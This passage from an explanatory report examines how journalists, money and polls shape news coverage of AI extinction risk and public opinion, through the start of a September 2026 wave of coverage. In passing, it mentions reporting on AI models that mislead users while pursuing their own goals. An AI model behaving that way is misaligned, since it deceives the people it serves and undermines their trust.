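Blottiere acknowledges this problem. The pandemic made it hard to watch journalists at work, so the thesis describes how they perceived their practice, which may differ from what they did. Interviewing the people journalists deal with can partly remedy this. For *Stepping on Toes* (2024), Schwinges, Lock and colleagues interviewed 15 European journalists and 15 lobbyists for large technology companies about their dealings with each other, so readers can compare the two accounts.

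The larger gap in the research is the link between what reporters say and what they write. *Freezing out* (2023), another study from the Shaping AI team, combines interviews with a computer analysis of topics in five Canadian newspapers, and argues that routine newsmaking cools down debates about AI. But it compares what a group of journalists said with the coverage as a whole. To show that a pressure changes stories, researchers need to follow the same reporters as the pressure changes. The closure of the technology section at *La Presse* would be a good opportunity to do this. If the reporters who moved to the business pages wrote more favourably about AI afterwards, while technology reporters at other papers did not, the move would be a likely cause. Such a study needs reporters' names, but interviewees often agree to talk only if researchers remove their names.

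### Norms, knowledge and reputation

Many journalists say they resist these pressures. A Chinese newspaper reporter told Kuai that journalists can't simply accept and amplify a claim that AI will change the world. Others said they choose sources for their credibility and professional reputation. For a story on the danger of faked videos, one reporter interviewed the police as well as technology companies, and wrote the piece to give readers practical advice on how to spot a fake.

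Knowledge of the technology makes scepticism more useful. Radhika Rajkumar, an editor at the technology site ZDNet, told The Objective that a reporter who doesn't understand a product can't measure it against what a marketing executive says about it. Vicsek and colleagues found reporters adding criticism to company-sourced stories, which suggests that some do use such knowledge. A reputation for accuracy should matter more to specialists, who will face the same sources and readers next month, than to a general reporter who writes about AI once a year. But specialists also depend most on access, so the reporters who know the technology best aren't always the most independent.

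Professional caution can lead journalists to leave out warnings as well as exaggeration. A journalist at a national broadcaster told Kuai about forums where some experts say AI is not yet a threat and others say its safety is an immediate concern. When it is hard to tell who is right, the journalist said, the newsroom might leave out some of these voices, especially any that seem "overly radical". The newsroom does this to avoid misinforming people, but its audience then doesn't learn that experts disagree about the danger.

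One of the Canadian interviews shows how slowly this restraint can work. Around 2016, companies began telling a newsroom about the miracles of AI. The editor later assigned three journalists, including himself, to look for good industrial uses of it in Quebec. They found only trivial examples, and the journalist interviewed concluded that the newsroom had "been had" for two years. The most promising lead was a firm that dried fruit and said its AI would be running within days. The reporter visited, saw that the system wasn't ready, wrote the article anyway and held it back. When he called again in 2021, the system still wasn't working. Holding the article back kept him from publishing a false success story, but he didn't report the failure either.

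## Clicks, licensing deals and grants as influences on coverage

News organisations earn money from clicks on AI stories, from licensing their articles to AI companies, and from grants that pay reporters' salaries. Each kind of income gives a newsroom a reason to prefer some stories to others. To find out whether the money influenced coverage, researchers have to compare what the newsroom published with what it would have published without the money, which is much harder than finding out who paid the newsroom.

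### Negative headlines and clicks

The best evidence on traffic comes from Upworthy, an American website known for headlines that tempted people to click. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials from January 2013 to April 2015. They covered about 105,000 headline variations, which were shown more than 370 million times. Some trials varied only the picture, so the main analysis uses 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines, shown about 205 million times.

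Each trial compared headlines for the same story, so a gloomy subject alone couldn't produce the result. The researchers used a dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%.

The 2.3% increase is relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. If 100,000 people see such a headline, one more negative word raises the number of clicks from 1,390 to about 1,422, a gain of 32. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one trial, two headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons each contained one negative word, but their click rates were 1.10% and 0.66%, a difference of 440 clicks for every 100,000 people.

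The result has survived several checks. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the tests. Robertson's team got nearly identical results without those tests. *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (Reiss and Roggenkamp, 2025) used two language models instead of word counts to judge the tone of the headlines. It also found that negative headlines got more clicks, but not that positive ones got fewer.

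In the Upworthy trials, headlines with more words about sadness got more clicks, those with more words about fear got fewer, and words about anger made no clear difference. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would attract readers. A headline about extinction is more likely to contain words about fear than about sadness, so the trials give little reason to expect that extinction stories would win clicks.

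Stories that blame somebody may attract more readers. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), another analysis of the Upworthy data, found that negativity about out-groups (groups other than one's own) raised engagement by 14.1%, while negativity about in-groups raised it by only 1.6%. If AI news works the same way, an attack on greedy technology bosses should draw more readers than a warning about software that nobody controls.

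Upworthy was a single site, and its methods were new when the trials began. Its headlines drew fewer clicks as the years passed. The researchers sorted the headlines into seven topics, none of them technology. Negative words had their strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, which today might include stories about AI regulation and job losses.

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, draws on a much broader set of tests, combining over 150,000 headline experiments from 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative headlines did no better than others, but the effect differed greatly from site to site. In follow-up experiments with 8,369 people, those looking for credible news suspected that negative headlines were meant to manipulate them and became less interested in reading the articles. For people who wanted entertainment, the same language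 could make a headline more appealing. The closest topic to technology news in the follow-up experiments was a NASA mission to Mars.

If that explanation is right, trying to attract readers could lead an entertainment site to use alarming AI headlines and a serious newspaper to avoid them. The same explanation could also explain why Upworthy's results differ from the average.

Social media data are mixed on whether negative news gets more engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined about six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than others, and roughly as many shares. But the study was observational, and the negative posts covered different events from the rest. *Negative online news articles are shared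 more to social media* reaches the opposite conclusion about links that users post themselves.

Many newspapers have turned to subscriptions, so they depend on more than clicks. In the speech *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, A. G. Sulzberger (2026), the publisher of *The New York Times*, said that newspapers' advertising income had fallen by 80% over two decades. If a thousand page views earn ten dollars in advertising, the 32 extra clicks in the example are worth 32 cents. One reader who finds the headline manipulative and cancels a ten-dollar monthly subscription costs the newspaper as much each month as it gains from about thirty such headlines.

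The headline trials also measured only readers' behaviour, not how editors responded to it. Even after this testing, Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found 3.6 positive headlines about AI for every negative one. Seeking traffic may make some AI headlines more alarming, but if so, other influences usually outweigh it.

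None of these studies reports separate results for headlines about AI. Anyone with the data from the 398 platforms could check whether the negative versions won for AI stories. It would be harder to tell whether editors then wrote more headlines like the winners or commissioned different stories.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Publishers also do business with the companies they cover. In a licensing deal, an AI company gets permission to use a publisher's articles, usually in return for money, software or links to the publisher's site. Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

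News Corp was one of the largest publishers to sign a licensing deal. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times* of London, *The Sun* and *The Australian* among the titles covered. The Guardian Media Group followed in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT users would get extended summaries of *The Guardian*'s reporting and that the publisher would roll out OpenAI's software across its business. The market is still growing, and Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations on undisclosed terms.

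Other publishers have gone to court. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for using its articles to build AI products. A federal court in Manhattan is now handling that suit with about a dozen similar ones. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the main issue is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from articles rather than reproducing them. The publishers say the companies copied their work without a license and that the resulting products compete with it. In September 2026 the parties asked the judge to decide the question without a trial, and in November he approved 56 briefs from outside groups.

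A newspaper could be gentler towards an AI company if they have a licensing deal, because a hostile series might endanger the renewal. It could be harsher if it is suing the company, because the newspaper's owner gains if judges and the public come to see AI companies as thieves. These pressures most directly affect stories about copyright, lost traffic and the companies' conduct. Their effect on coverage of extinction is much less clear. In his speech, for example, Sulzberger accuses AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property", but mentions biological attacks and loss of control only in passing, before turning to what AI will do to the news.

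*The New York Times* had spent more than $20 million on its lawsuit by the time of the speech, but Sulzberger also says that the vast majority of news publishers expect no significant income from AI companies. For most newsrooms, the money is therefore too small or too unlikely to tempt them much, though the hope of a deal could still have some effect on coverage.

Many publishers have conflicting ties to AI companies. *The New York Times* is suing some of them and has also signed licensing deals. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal.

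Some outlets disclose their financial ties to AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports on OpenAI's funding of local news and discloses at the end that OpenAI can use part of Axios' archive, helps fund its expansion into several cities and provides it with some AI tools. The note adds that "Axios has editorial independence". Readers who see the note can be more careful, but they can't tell from it whether the deal changed the article.

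Existing research doesn't settle whether licensing deals influence coverage. *Journalism Zero* (2025), a report from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, draws on interviews with 34 people, mostly news executives and editors, about relations between publishers and technology companies. Their opinions of licensing deals ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money". But the interviews were about business, and the researchers did not analyse the interviewees' coverage. The content analyses of AI news by Ryazanov, Allaham, Piper and their colleagues compare coverage by period, country or political leaning, but they don't compare outlets that have deals with outlets that don't.

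Comparing only the two groups' recent coverage would be misleading, because differences between them may predate the licensing deals. In the sample Vicsek and colleagues studied, *The Wall Street Journal* stressed AI's benefits twice as often as *The Washington Post* did. Those articles appeared in 2021 and 2022, long before News Corp's deal.

The comparison needs articles from before and after each deal, at outlets that signed and at similar ones that didn't. If critical articles fell from 40% to 30% of OpenAI coverage at the outlets that signed and from 40% to 34% at the others, the deals could explain about four points of the ten-point fall. Researchers should also check whether each outlet became less critical of only its partner or of every AI company. If its coverage of a rival with which it had no deal softened equally, the cause may be a change in its editors' views on AI. *Folha*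 is a useful case because its relationship with OpenAI reversed, and João Magalhães and Rik Smit had already studied its AI coverage up to 2023.

The *New York Times* articles in which Barakat found so many people from the industry quoted appeared in the three months after the paper sued, so the suit evidently didn't stop its reporters from relying on the industry. This is weak evidence, because there is no figure from before the suit for comparison and the reporters may have quoted these people in critical stories.

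Ownership ties a media outlet to an AI company more closely than a licensing deal does. In 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, an online technology talk show that The Nation (2026) estimates reaches around 70,000 viewers per episode. The show will report to OpenAI's head of communications but keep control of its programming and guests. The Decoder calls those promises contradictory, since OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff. TBPN's hosts were already friendly to the industry and banged a gong when guests brought good news, so a change in tone might be hard to detect even under OpenAI's ownership.

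### Grants for AI reporting

The dispute over grants centres on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American non-profit launched in 2022. It trains early-career journalists and pays them while they work in established newsrooms, which have included Bloomberg, *Time*, *The Guardian*, NBC News, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. The 2025 programme offered a $50,000 stipend and a nine-month placement.

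Several of Tarbell's funders are worried that AI could cause human extinction. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the fortunes of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz signed the 2023 extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. These donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists donors with less obvious ties to the movement, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation.

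Supporters say the money pays for reporting that the market neglects. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by a Tarbell employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that income from clicks rarely rewards in-depth work and that AI is hard to cover without expertise. It cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time, not counting Tarbell fellows. Its example of good reporting is a Vox investigation into OpenAI's secrecy agreements, which the company then changed. The essay also says journalism differs from advocacy because it "leads with questions rather than answers".

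In the same essay, the employee complains that many outlets treat talk of highly capable AI as marketing hype. A reader replied that support for journalism shouldn't depend on such views, and that scepticism about rapid progress is legitimate. The employee called this "really fair pushback" and conceded that the outlets had some basis for their view.

The argument became public in late 2025, after NBC News published a Tarbell fellow's story reporting that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, writes that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. NBC then added a disclosure to the article. Tani's outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's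 work.

Critics say that funders can influence the news without editing individual articles. Downes argues that Tarbell does this by selecting the fellows. A programme could choose only people who already find extinction plausible, give them complete freedom, and still increase the number of stories about it. Money also affects which jobs exist. The Examiner notes that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, and that the number of fellows grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. If the estimate of 20 full-time AI journalists was roughly right, the 2025 fellows nearly doubled the total.

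Tarbell answers that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and the fellows' work. "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles," its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions, and people familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. This is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories, and nobody quoted in the dispute has given an example of a donor doing so. But it doesn't answer Downes's objection about selection, because the firewall applies only after the fellows are chosen. The Examiner quotes a statement on Tarbell's website that it evaluates applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but outsiders can't check that without knowing whom Tarbell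 turned down.

The Examiner's own evidence of a tilt is weak. Its review of articles by the 2025 fellows found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but it reports no comparison with other AI journalists, who also wrote a lot about both that year. Most of the subjects it lists are everyday harms, including deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy use of data centres. The stories closest to the funders' main worry are about models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals. The fellows also wrote some favourable stories about AI, and Tani notes that some of their work criticised Anthropic, a company often associated with the safety movement.

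AI companies fund journalism too. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools, training and partnerships for journalists, beginning with the journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. Google and Facebook had each promised a billion dollars for news in 2020 and 2021, then cut back. The Pulitzer Center reports that critics called such funding "philanthrocapitalism" and said it made newsrooms more dependent on the companies. A journalist who learned about AI from OpenAI's materials as a student may ask different questions from one whose salary came from the Future of Life Institute, but this is no better proven than the charge against Tarbell.

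Researchers could use Tarbell's own records to test both halves of the criticism. They could compare the later articles of applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a lasting difference in how often they wrote about extinction would probably come from the fellowship. To measure the effect of selection, researchers could compare what winners wrote before applying with the earlier work of the other applicants.

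## What the coverage does to public opinion

News about AI can change public opinion in at least four ways. It can make people aware that a technology or a danger exists, make them worry about it, raise their estimate of how likely the danger is, or make them want politicians to deal with it before other problems. These don't always change together, so someone may think AI will probably destroy humanity one day but still choose a candidate based on the cost of rent.

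### A panel study in the Netherlands

Dubèl and colleagues, the Dutch researchers who found no clear sign of a moral panic over ChatGPT, also tested whether the news changed its readers' minds. They combined 2,056 articles, published by 17 print and online outlets from January to October 2023, with a panel survey that asked the same people the same questions about ChatGPT in four rounds over those ten months. They recruited 2,216 adults. After people dropped out and the researchers removed careless respondents, the analysis covered 1,212 people in the first round and 750 in the last.

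Coverage of ChatGPT rose, then fell. Its overall tone stayed stable, although the share of negative sentences shrank slightly and the share of neutral ones grew. Meanwhile, the share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. The survey itself may have contributed, since people can learn that ChatGPT exists from being asked about it.

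Opinions changed much less. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average answer was 3.58 in the first round and 3.59 in the last. It dipped to 3.32 in March and April, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and campaigners published the pause letter. But only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered this question, and that group had just grown from 56% to 73% of the panel. The average may have fallen because the newcomers were more sceptical than those who had heard of it early.

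To find out whether the news had any influence, the researchers used linkage analysis, which joins each person's answers to the content of the outlets that person uses. Respondents reported on how many days in a typical week they used each outlet. The researchers multiplied that number by the outlet's ChatGPT articles in the four weeks before a survey round, added up the results and took the natural logarithm, which reduces the influence of a few very heavy readers:

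exposure = ln (sum over all outlets of days per week × number of articles)

Suppose a woman reads a newspaper five days a week and visits a news site two days a week. The newspaper has run 30 articles about ChatGPT and the site has run 10. Her total is 5 × 30 + 2 × 10 = 170, and her score is about 5.1. To measure exposure to a particular tone, the researchers also multiplied each outlet's part of the total by a score for how positive or negative the outlet had been.

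Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, those with higher exposure were more likely to learn of it by the next round. The model predicts that 54% of people one standard deviation above average exposure would do so, compared with 45% of people one standard deviation below. It controls for age, education, digital skills, enthusiasm for technology, and television and social media use, but keen newspaper readers may still differ in other ways, such as having colleagues who talk about new software.

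Respondents whose outlets covered ChatGPT more negatively did not become more likely to think it would make society worse, and those whose outlets treated it as more momentous did not come to expect a larger effect. The models adjusted for each person's previous answer, so they tested whether opinions had changed. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the study could have missed a shift of about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale for one standard deviation more negative news, but probably not a much larger one.

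### Why a real effect could stay hidden

That limit applies only to exposure as the researchers measured it, which roughly reflects what people read. Two people who open the same newspaper every day get the same score, even if one reads the technology pages and the other reads only the football pages. Someone who buys it twice a week for its AI coverage scores lower than both. The researchers asked about reading habits only once, in the first round, and the scores leave out articles shared by friends and television reports.

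Random errors like these push an estimated effect towards zero. If half the variation in the exposure scores is noise, the estimate will be about half the size of the true effect, so a small effect may be impossible to tell from chance. Dubèl and colleagues suggest using software that records which articles people open.

Linkage analysis also works only when people's exposure differs. Suppose everyone in the country read about Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 warning in a newspaper or heard about it at work, and became slightly more worried. Heavy and light readers would have changed by the same amount, so the analysis would show no effect.

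The same rough measure could still detect learning, because people can learn that ChatGPT exists from any article about it, but their opinions depend on which articles they read and what they already think. The study also can't show whether stories about extinction make people fear it, because the survey measured opinions of ChatGPT's effect on society in general and the software measured the tone of sentences about ChatGPT.

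### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction coverage often argue that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and faked images. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

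The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect participants' answers.

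Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. Lower ratings of present harms would suggest that the headlines distracted participants from them.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
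|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests. Of the effects in the table, only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remained significant. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of present harms.

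Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individual readers care less about present harms, but it doesn't settle whether extinction talk distracts institutions. A participant can give high ratings to both kinds of danger, while a newspaper has one lead story and a parliament has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes likewise says only that talking about distant dangers need not make people less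 alert to current ones.

Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment in AI, which led to more concern about extinction. If so, investment and concern would rise together even if neither the concern nor its coverage attracted any money.

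### Immediate effects and lasting ones

The experiments found that news can change people's answers about AI, while the Dutch study found no effect of coverage on opinion. Both results can be right, partly because the studies measured opinion at different times. Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave their ratings in the same survey in which they read the headlines, while the Dutch respondents answered after four weeks of ordinary news. If a shift of 0.25 points halved every week, less than 0.02 points would remain after four weeks, far too little for the Dutch survey to detect.

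Participants in the experiments also read five headlines in a row with the same message, whereas a Dutch reader might see one alarming headline among unrelated stories, and the next day an article about software that finds tumours. The questions differed too. Someone who has just read about an AI catastrophe is more likely to change their answer about whether AI could cause one than their general view of whether ChatGPT is good for society.

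By 2024 even the control group had lived through more than a year of heavy AI coverage, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. That effect could be much smaller than the effect of the first warnings in 2023. It could also be larger than the effect that would usually stay with readers. Surveying the same participants again after a week and a month would show how fast it fades.

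### Korean news and its readers' comments

Readers' comments show what some people talk about after seeing a story. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, compared 56,468 South Korean articles mentioning generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) with 68,393 comments on them. The articles appeared on the news portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. Unlike the Dutch coverage of ChatGPT, the South Korean coverage grew steadily, with sudden spikes.

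The researchers used software to group texts by topic. The largest news topics were business uses of AI, robots, new products, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. The largest comment topic was short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Other commenters argued about iPhones and Samsung's Galaxy phones, the regulation of games, or losses on cryptocurrencies. Many evidently read the articles as investors or customers.

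Kim and Jung then compared the wording of each topic with definitions of 22 risks, using a similarity score on which 1 would be a perfect match. These were the five closest matches:

| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
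| 5 | Invented facts (0.508) | Leaks of information (0.482) |

Three risks appear in both lists, but jobs appear only among the comments and cybersecurity only among the articles. Kim and Jung conclude that the media had limited power to set the public's agenda, but their evidence is weak. Three of the five scores for comments fall below 0.5, the lowest score they treat as meaningful. They also collected at most the ten most-liked comments per article, and on average only about 1.2, so a small and unusual group of readers represents the public.

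The comparison can't show whether the articles influenced commenters. People comment on the article in front of them, so the topics overlap even if the article persuades nobody. Commenters may also ignore a danger because they already agree with the article. The list of 22 risks does not include extinction, although one commenter compared ChatGPT to the film *Terminator*.

### Worry about extinction since 2022

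Polls cover far more people than the panel or the comments, but pollsters seldom repeat the same question about AI, and Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data over long periods are rare. One British series began in 2016, before ChatGPT. The polling company YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reports that this share rose suddenly by ten points in that year's survey, after six years of tracking. By then Britons had seen both ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so the poll can't separate their effects.

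The best American polling series starts in April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov has repeated the question several times, and the marketing publication MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024.

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
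|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

Since late 2024, YouGov has mostly surveyed about 1,100 people at a time, with a margin of error of roughly four points. Two such polls have to differ by more than about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 46% to 36% and the later rise to 45% are large enough, but the rise from 43% to 45% isn't.

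Answers to a different question show the same dip and recovery. Bentley University and Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Releases alone evidently don't keep people worried, since developers released new models throughout 2024 and concern about extinction was still ten points lower at the end of that year than in April 2023.

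Concern also split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by mid-September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could try the same chatbots, so if people were reacting only to the products, concern should have changed in both. In a 27-country study, Allaham's team found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, at least until October 2024, so different news sources may not explain the split. Liberals may instead have followed politicians they trust, or come to distrust the companies and the government responsible for AI.

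### Worry, likelihood and priority

"Concerned" can mean that people think extinction is likely, or that they think it would be terrible. Other polls ask about likelihood directly. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll of 1,770 American adults found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. News reports can overstate how certain people are, as Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* does by turning "somewhat likely" into a firm prediction.

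A poll for the magazine The Argument, conducted in May and June 2026, produced a much lower figure. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The wording and samples differed from October's, so the figures don't show that belief in extinction had halved. Wording can affect answers even when it logically should make little difference. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who said so about AI a few weeks later. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The gap is small enough to be chance, so a difference of a few points between two polls can mean little.

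In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. On these figures, only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two. According to Jain's headline, the others "don't care", but they may put rent or health care first because those problems are urgent, or because they see nothing a politician could do about AI.

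People also worry more about everyday dangers than about extinction. In spring 2026, 18% of Americans told YouGov (2026) they were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% for misleading fake video and audio, 54% for loss of privacy and 45% for jobs being replaced. This ranking resembles the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and nothing in it suggests that three years of extinction warnings had distracted people from present harms.

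### Polls around September 2026

The wave of extinction coverage in September 2026 should have been a good opportunity to measure a change in public opinion. Several pollsters asked about extinction that month and found high levels of concern. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and possibly about the same poll, reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 73% concerned about a potential threat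 to human survival.

Some of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% six months later comes from wording. A "potential threat to human survival" is milder than "the end of the human race", so more people will say it concerns them. Seeing a moderate risk is also different from thinking destruction is likely. Yahoo and YouGov do not appear to have published a repeat of their October 2025 question since the wave, and YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives may predate most of it.

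The clearest sign of a change comes from a poll of 18 to 21 September, in which Democrats were the most likely to call AI's risks very serious (53%, against 29% of Republicans). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the rise in concern. But concern had been growing since 2025, so some of the September increase would probably have happened without the wave. Simple before-and-after counts of articles are misleading for the same reason. Separating the wave's effect from the existing trend would require asking the same question several times in the months before September and several more times afterwards.

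Despite their high concern about AI, Americans wanted to slow its development but not end it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac found that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

### People's own use of chatbots

People also form opinions of AI by using it. The share of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly rose from 32% in June 2025 to 37% in spring 2026, according to YouGov (2025) and a later YouGov survey. Use grew as concern rose, so using AI could have caused some of the concern that seems to come from the news.

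Regular users are more favourable towards AI than Americans overall. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad. Among all Americans, 26% expected it to be good and 47% bad. People who had only watched others use AI were especially pessimistic in March 2026, when 62% told YouGov that its effects would be mostly or entirely negative. Yet Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found that views of AI had become more negative as use rose. Either something else outweighed any favourable effect of using AI, or people who already liked AI were the ones who chose to use it.

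Using AI does not necessarily make people more comfortable with it. YouGov found in February 2026 that young adults are more likely than older Americans to have used AI, yet Pew Research Center (2026) reports that they have grown increasingly wary of it and fear it will take jobs. For those looking for a first job, both the news and experience of what a chatbot can do may add to that fear.

Familiarity with AI may also affect fear of extinction differently from general opinion of AI. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of all Americans. Their knowledge was self-rated and may have come from the news rather than from using chatbots. But finding a chatbot useful every day can also make someone worry about what its successors will be able to do.

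The Dutch panel could help separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of news about it. Dubèl and colleagues asked respondents whether they had tried ChatGPT and whether they used it regularly, but their analysis distinguished only between people who had heard of it and people who hadn't. Researchers could use the same data to test whether respondents who started using ChatGPT between two rounds changed their opinion more than those who had only read about it.

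## The September 2026 wave of extinction coverage

The September wave began on Tuesday 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. More senior people had given similar warnings since 2023 and attracted far less attention, so the episode is a useful test of what sets off coverage of extinction.

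### From an exclusive to media programmes

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story with an exclusive published just before 8 p.m. in New York, and within twenty minutes Coxon announced his resignation on X. The most exact times come from an opinion piece hostile to Coxon and Anthropic in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030.

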